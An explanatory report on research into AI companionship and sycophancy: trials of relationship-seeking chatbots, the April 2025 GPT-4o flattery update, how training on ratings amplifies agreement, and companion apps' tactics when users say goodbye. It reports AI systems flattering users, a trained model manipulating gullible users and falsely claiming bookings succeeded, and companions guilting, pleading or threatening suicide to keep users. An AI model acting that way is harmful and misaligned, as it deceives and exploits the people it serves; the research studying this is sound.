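| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the end |

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging, but slightly more than half of the change came from other people finding the distant ones more engaging. A company that chose between the two based on first impressions would overestimate how much its customers would prefer the relationship-seeking version a month later.

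Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week on average across all the settings, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. Novelty also wears off in human friendships as attachment grows, but friends usually come to understand each other better. People in this trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially with the relationship-seeking versions.

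Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1, the strongest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine displays too much emotion or claims to have lived a life. They also had another AI model score 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025, and estimated that the typical one from 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3, already fairly close to the peak.

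The researchers also observed behaviour, because people may misreport their feelings. At the end of the trial, they announced that the servers would shut down and let people either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Both options paid the same, but saying goodbye took longer. In the daily trial, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than the others. Some were probably just being polite, since many people say "please" to machines, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Goodbyes were also fairly common at the most distant setting, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% at the other settings.

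A month of using relationship-seeking AI also increased people's stated likelihood of using AI for companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing their own lives instead of politics increased this stated likelihood by 7.5 points. A single session had no detectable effect on it a month later. The researchers did not check whether people acted on these intentions. Still, a third of the participants in the daily trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial, so many of them would have known what they were predicting.

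### Memory mattered less than manner

Giving the chatbot a memory did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful, although people noticed the difference. People whose chatbot had a memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the others. Memory also made the chatbot seem 3 points more like a friend and AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious, but the relationship-seeking manner had a larger effect on both. Even people whose chatbot had no memory rated it 13 points higher on remembering if it was relationship-seeking, so a warm manner may give people much of the feeling that a chatbot knows them.

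Someone used to treating a chatbot as a companion may also soon treat another one that way, even if it wasn't designed to be a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk with a plain research chatbot once a week. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

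### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two normally go together, since people who enjoy a café want to go back. But they can separate, and a gambler may feel driven to return to a slot machine long after it has stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot each day, and wanting by how sad they were each week that the conversations were over. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

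| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more showed what the researchers call a signal of dependency. The relationship-seeking versions made this pattern more common by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. It was about 9 points more common, or one extra person in every 11, among people who discussed their own lives with a relationship-seeking version than among people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The first combination is closer to how people use a companion app.

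This separation is a warning sign because enjoyment no longer explains why a person keeps using the chatbot. A company that measured only how often people used its product could not tell whether they enjoyed it or merely missed it when they stopped.

But the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was addicted. Sadness was the only measure of wanting, and people can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one. The classification also counted even a small rise in sadness, which tended to rise for everyone in the last week. The researchers paid people to talk with the chatbot each day, so the trial doesn't show how many would have sought it out unprompted or neglected something else to do so. Larger doses of an addictive drug usually make dependence worse, but the chatbot's strongest setting reduced attachment. Kirk and colleagues think heavy use of social media, which does harm mainly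 by taking time from sleep, exercise and friends, may be a better comparison.

### No measurable gain in health

If people grew more attached to the chatbot because it was good for them, their health should have improved. Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness, and contact with friends and relatives. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

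People who used relationship-seeking versions ended the month with the same emotional health as people who used relationship-avoiding ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, plausible range −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health was 0.04 SD better (range −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small benefit, whereas many of the AI tutor trials were too small to detect a modest one. Conversations with the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this gain also shrank over the month.

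These figures compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they would miss any benefit or harm common to both. A rough check is to compare people who used the chatbot for a month with those who had only one session. Those who spent the month discussing their own lives had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, and those who spent it debating policy were about 0.09 SD better off. Within the daily trial, which assigned topics at random, people who talked about their own lives had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who talked about politics. The researchers interpret this more as a missed opportunity than as direct harm. They tested a general-purpose model, and a chatbot designed for therapy might do better.

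### Relief for an hour and relief for a month

Several experiments have found that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues had 601 people recruited online each spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, talking to a chatbot presented as a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers excluded about half for failing a comprehension check that many had apparently found confusing, but the results held when they were included. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas reports that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did and better than YouTube. People felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard. In a week of daily use, the relief came each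 day but did not build up.

A trial at the University of British Columbia tested for a more lasting effect. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, reports on 296 students in their first term. They were randomly assigned to spend two weeks exchanging daily messages with another first-year student, exchanging daily messages with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Chatting with Sam eased students' negative moods but reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did.

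The trials measured loneliness differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and after a conversation, while the students reported how often they felt left out or lacked company. A chat can make a student less lonely for an hour without giving them more company during the rest of the day.

The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy in its messages than the human partners did, so a lack of kindness doesn't explain its failure. But students offered much less empathy to Sam than to one another, and Li suspects that people feel they matter when they can support someone else. De Freitas notes that some companion apps exploit this desire to support others by simulating distress when a user tries to leave. A fellow student can benefit from support, and can also introduce a lonely person to others.

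The human partners had an unfair advantage because the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, though memory made little difference in the British trial. Most of the students were only mildly lonely and had plenty of people around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the trial, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly people. Nobody in the trial was that isolated, so it cannot show what a chatbot would do for them.

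Results from other trials are mixed. De Freitas's review cites a six-week trial in which college students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. But because the comparison group was given nothing in its place, the trial cannot separate the effect of the companion from the effect of having something pleasant to do each day.

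In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in satisfaction with their social lives. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

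Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 people from the word-game group who answered a follow-up survey (62%) said they had kept playing, while only 14 of the 65 from the Replika group (22%) said they had kept using the app. The word games were therefore more habit-forming than the companion among people randomly assigned to them, which is evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But the result may not apply to Replika's real users, most of whom chose the app, often because they were lonely or wanted someone to talk to. And if a few people in a group became strongly attached, the group's average would barely change.

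In the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike. Those who saw it that way tended to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends. Yet the questionnaire on their social lives showed no matching change. People may therefore misjudge what a companion has done for them, much as the Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned with GPT-4.

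### Why heavy users may be lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But the trial attracted attention because people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on these measures, whichever version they had.

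The finding about heavy use is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes a day the researchers asked for. Lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, and as a result she talks to the chatbot longer each night and ends the month lonelier than she began it. Adjusting for participants' loneliness on the first day would not remove this problem, because the break-up came later.

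The associations were also very small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, and people used the chatbot for an average of only a little over five minutes a day. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so this could have happened anyway. The results give little reason to think that a few minutes a day does much harm, but they don't show what hours a day would do.

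Surveys have the same problem with cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship with lower wellbeing and less contact with people, but some people may turn to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with the closest bonds were much more likely to say the relationship gave them care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly associated with general loneliness. Participants answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether they had become more or less lonely since meeting their AI.

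*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned some participants to stop using AI for two weeks. The 306 people who stopped became slightly less lonely than the 319 who carried on, and spent more time with others. If stopping had no effect, a difference in loneliness that large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Because the trial changed people's AI use at random, it is better evidence than any survey that AI can displace human contact. However, participants gave up all AI, not just companions, so we can't tell whether the effect came from losing a companion or from having to ask colleagues for help with work.

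## GPT-4o and training on user approval

When Kirk and colleagues deliberately made a chatbot seek relationships, it also became more flattering. A company can make a model flattering by accident if it trains the model on what users like. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

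### The April 2025 update

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea users suggested, according to VentureBeat (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

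*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's written instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up and a penalty for those they marked with a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check it.

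Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on all three, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

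### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no advance notice, and that old conversations with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

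Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called it a partner and said losing it without warning was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why the keenest users objected than of how many people felt the same way.

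On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If OpenAI still had the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. The share understates the model's appeal, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for people who paid. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model. Some business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until April 2026.

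*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers attachment strong enough to make people resist a model's retirement a safety problem in itself. A company that finds a fault in such a model may hesitate to withdraw it. But the protests do not show that sycophancy caused the attachment. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so the protesters were mostly defending other versions of GPT-4o. Some simply thought GPT-5 was worse at creative work.

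### How ratings become flattery

To train a model on people's preferences, a developer has it write several answers to the same message and asks people which they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer by how much people are predicted to like it. The developer then adjusts the original model to give high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

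Suppose a student shows a chatbot her letter applying for a summer job. One candidate answer calls the letter excellent. The other points out that her opening paragraph is all about what she wants from the job, and suggests spending an evening rewriting it. These invented figures show how the two answers might do:

| | Flattering answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer it straight away, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
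| Students who get an interview within a month, out of 100 given this answer | 10 | 25 |

In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the flattering answer is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is that answer's score minus the other's. If the probability is 60%, d is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and e^d is 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds that the model gives the flattering answer by e^(βd), or 1.5^β, where β represents how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

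If the model flattered 30% of such students before training, the odds of flattery were 3 to 7. With β at 5, training raises them to about 3.3 to 1, so the model flatters 76% of students. With β at 10, it flatters 96%, even though raters had only a mild preference for flattery. The calculation doesn't include whether students got interviews. If raters had judged the answers a month later by who got an interview, the honest answer would have scored higher, and the same training would have made the model more honest.

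After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help in cases like the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people ended up liking a warm chatbot less than their first impressions suggested. It would not always help the student, because she may never find out that nobody called because of her letter.

The formula for how training changes the odds describes an idealised process analysed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The researchers also tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing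 the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore also reward honesty when raters prefer it.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but it would make thumbs-up ratings especially risky, since those come from the person who asked. They propose subtracting points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. That requires a program that can reliably detect such agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief.

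### Learning which users to exploit

The April update affected so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. An earlier experiment suggests that the damage could be harder to spot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the model played a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to encourage them.

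The researchers then made the users more realistic. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to the others. It still did this when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible, because it could use other differences between the groups.

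Adding examples from standard safety training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. In another set of conversations, the model learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the lying stopped, but the first model began to talk people out of making the trip. The manipulative models often scored much the same on standard sycophancy tests as they had before training.

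The users were simulated, most of them by a small model from 2024, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that a model can learn to exploit a small minority of users without being told to. A company that measured only average satisfaction would see it rise while this was happening.

### Advice after a quarrel

People often ask chatbots for advice about quarrels, where a flattering answer may affect someone else as well as the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average. One person had left rubbish hanging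 from a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt about 1.0 points more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Telling people that advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but they were just as easily swayed.

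Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so nobody knows how many participants went on to apologise. Some participants may have been right about their quarrel, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. Because the experiments had no neutral chatbot, part of the difference may have come from the criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side, after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism explains some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

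Their main trial lasted three weeks and enrolled 1,364 American adults. One group had no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose problems in which the user's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

People with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than those with the neutral version, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, or 0.20 SD lower. They spent about as much time with others as before. People with the neutral version felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version this gap was only 0.13 points, and the researchers' analysis links the lower satisfaction to the smaller gap.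 A friend who asks an awkward question may seem less understanding to someone who has just talked to a chatbot that never does.

People who used the sycophantic version also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of people who used the other versions. The effects were small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow or fade. The effects were no larger among people with few social ties, so Ibrahim and colleagues worry about slight changes across hundreds of millions of users as well as severe harm to a few.

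They also cite a survey in which 12% of American teenagers said they used chatbots for personal support. The experiments recruited adults, who have had more years of friendships to compare a chatbot with than a 13-year-old has.

### Warmth, choice and testing

Many people who miss GPT-4o say that its warmth did them good. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said that the model's understanding had changed their daily life. But a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user. It could be kind to someone who has fallen out with her sister and still ask how the sister sees it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content, and a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. A trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that developers may have to work to separate warmth from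 agreement.

Others defend flattering models by arguing that adults are entitled to choose them. One #keep4o protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. Someone who wants encouragement while drafting a first novel may know what she is choosing. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and people who mistake flattery for impartial advice haven't knowingly chosen it.

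Respecting preferences is also a poor reason to train everyone's model on thumbs-up ratings, because a model trained to please the majority would also flatter the 45.4% who wanted something else. Letting each person choose a style avoids that problem, and OpenAI now offers controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But most people would still end up with the chatbot that made them less satisfied with their friends.

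AI companies have also begun to test for sycophancy. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch process and block a model's release over behavioural problems, even if users liked the model. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results Willison quoted in May 2026.

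The 9% is not directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, because they used only disputes in which other people had judged the user to be wrong. An average can also hide the pattern Williams and colleagues found, in which the model mistreats only a few users. A tester could detect this by sending a model the same question from users with different histories, some confident and some easily led, and comparing the answers.

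## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. A company that sells companionship has less reason to correct a chatbot that discourages users from leaving, because it loses money when they do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for this behaviour when users said goodbye.

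Only some people say goodbye to a chatbot. The researchers searched conversations for 60 parting phrases, such as "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. On some of these systems, the figure passed 50% in long conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply. De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company whose app makes money from engagement is tempted to use that moment.

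### What six apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in the paper's audit of 1,200 "real farewells", so no human user was leaving. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then sorted the companions' replies by tactic.

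Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast, used none of the tactics. The other five apps used at least one tactic in 37.4% of replies (374 of 1,000). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Tangermann, in *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, gives an overall rate of 43%, which does not match the paper's counts.

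| Tactic | Example | Share of the five apps' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 7.4% |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | An offer to show a selfie | 5.8% |
| Acting as if the user could not leave | "No, you're not going." | 5.0% |
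| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 1.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 37.4% because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a polite host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest. Even excluding that tactic, about a quarter of the replies would count as manipulative.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a high rate may partly reflect which characters are popular there. The conversations were also very short, so they show what a new user might encounter, but not what a companion says to someone who has confided in it for a year.

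### Curiosity and anger

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie responded with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could then stop or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

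| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Likelihood of quitting the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

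The paper's headline result is that manipulation raised engagement by "up to 14×", from 0.23 messages to 3.60. People spent less than a minute and a half longer in the chat. Some of the rise comes from how the comparison was set up, because the neutral goodbye ended the conversation, while anyone who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to write back. A friendly question without pressure might also have kept people chatting, but the researchers did not test one.

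The researchers tested whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Participants rated how curious, angry or guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and whether they had expected carrying on to be fun. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every tactic but not for the extra time, which suggests that people stayed just long enough to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra messages or time.

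People gave these ratings after the conversation, so they are weaker evidence than the results of the random assignment. But a second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding about enjoyment. The promise of "one more thing" raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change expected enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

People also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants answered politely. When Jessie pretended to grab one participant's arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

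The last column of the table matters most to a company. Pleading and grabbing made people much more willing to quit, but the hook that kept them longest had no detectable effect on their willingness to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Bad publicity might therefore lead companies to drop the crude tactics but keep the most effective one. The participants were all paid adults who had just met Jessie, so the experiments cannot show how a teenager would respond to a long-term companion.

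### Companions with needs of their own

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion as young adults, mostly between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

Several companions asked to be looked after. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him or only wanted something from him, however often she swore that she loved him. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject of his studies and asked what was worrying it. This reverses the infant attachment that John Bowlby described, in which the carer attends to the child's distress.

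Companions also commented on other people in the user's life. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her whatever others thought. A human friend might have said the same, but a friend may know the parents or have a reason to want peace in the family, while the companion had only her account. By contrast, when a Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion told her that this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have her companion.

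In the worst case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. A user of the site had created the companion, based on a character in a book who had a mental illness.

Interviews like these can show that something happens to real users and how it feels, which the farewell audit could not do because its users were simulated. They cannot show how common it is. Even if Chen and Hiniker had chosen their 16 participants at random, one suicide threat among them would be compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 30%. But they recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their companions. Participants also chose which chats to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies have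 designed companions to hold on to users, but users can describe only what a companion did, not why its makers allowed it.

### What a company earns when someone stays

One of the women said that arguing with her companion led her to pay for more messages. He would block her after an argument, and she had to win him back. Her app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, which she used up quickly when they argued.

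Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and extras such as additional messages. An app that sells messages or shows advertisements can earn more from a longer conversation, but a subscription app earns nothing extra and pays for the computing, so it depends on people not cancelling. Suppose, as an illustration, that a subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1 / 0.10 = 10 months and pays $200. If the company reduces cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays $250. That 25% increase in revenue per subscriber gives the company a strong reason to make leaving feel like a loss.

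The audit fits this explanation only loosely. Flourish, the only one of the six apps that sold no paid extras, never manipulated users. But among the other five, Chai shows advertisements and had the lowest rate of manipulation, while Replika shows none and had more than twice Chai's rate. With only six apps, which also differ in their models and characters, nobody can tell how much the source of income matters.

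### Written in, or picked up from people

A companion could learn to say "You're leaving already?" without anyone planning it. The human writing it was trained on includes hosts who protest when guests go and jealous lovers who block the door, and a model told to play a devoted boyfriend may respond as those characters do. Users can also write a possessive character themselves. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had relationships with general-purpose chatbots, and the student whose companion expressed fear of being dropped was using ChatGPT.

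Training on users' reactions could then strengthen whatever the model had already learned. Luka, the company behind Replika, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it refined its model using reactions such as "love" and "offensive", users' ratings of whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad, and snippets of chats with identifying details removed (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). If lonely users tended to tap "love" when Replika said it had missed them, the model could become clingier, much as GPT-4o became more flattering. The same training could also discourage guilt trips if users marked them as offensive. Luka's description does not show which happened.

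De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the farewell tactics come from. The apps' replies alone can't show this, but a company's own records could. If the written instructions tell a character to resist goodbyes, or if staff compared two farewells and kept the one that held people longer, the tactic is deliberate. If the same model resists goodbyes without those instructions, it probably learned to do so in training. The origin affects how much blame a company deserves at first, but it matters less once the company knows about the behaviour, since Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics.

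### The complaint and the fine against Replika's maker

In January 2025 three American campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups allege that Replika's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and used testimonials from people who did not exist, and that the app's humanlike design makes users emotionally dependent.

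Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the complaint also describes sales techniques. According to the complaint, a companion sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who clicks on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. Other offers allegedly arrive when a conversation is emotionally or sexually charged. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier told critics of the app's harmful replies that no one can account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved greatly. That is a reasonable answer about an unforeseen reply, but it would not explain a blurred picture linked to a payment page, which somebody would have had to build.

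These are allegations, and those about false statements, such as fake testimonials, would be easier to act on than those about emotional influence, such as a companion saying "I need you". Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, argued in 2024 that regulators should not decide which emotional responses to permit. But the FTC has acted against romantic lures before. Chen and Hiniker describe its case against Match Group, a dating company that used notices of supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. A permanent order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to make cancelling simpler. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to disclose how they profit from AI companions and what they do to protect minors.

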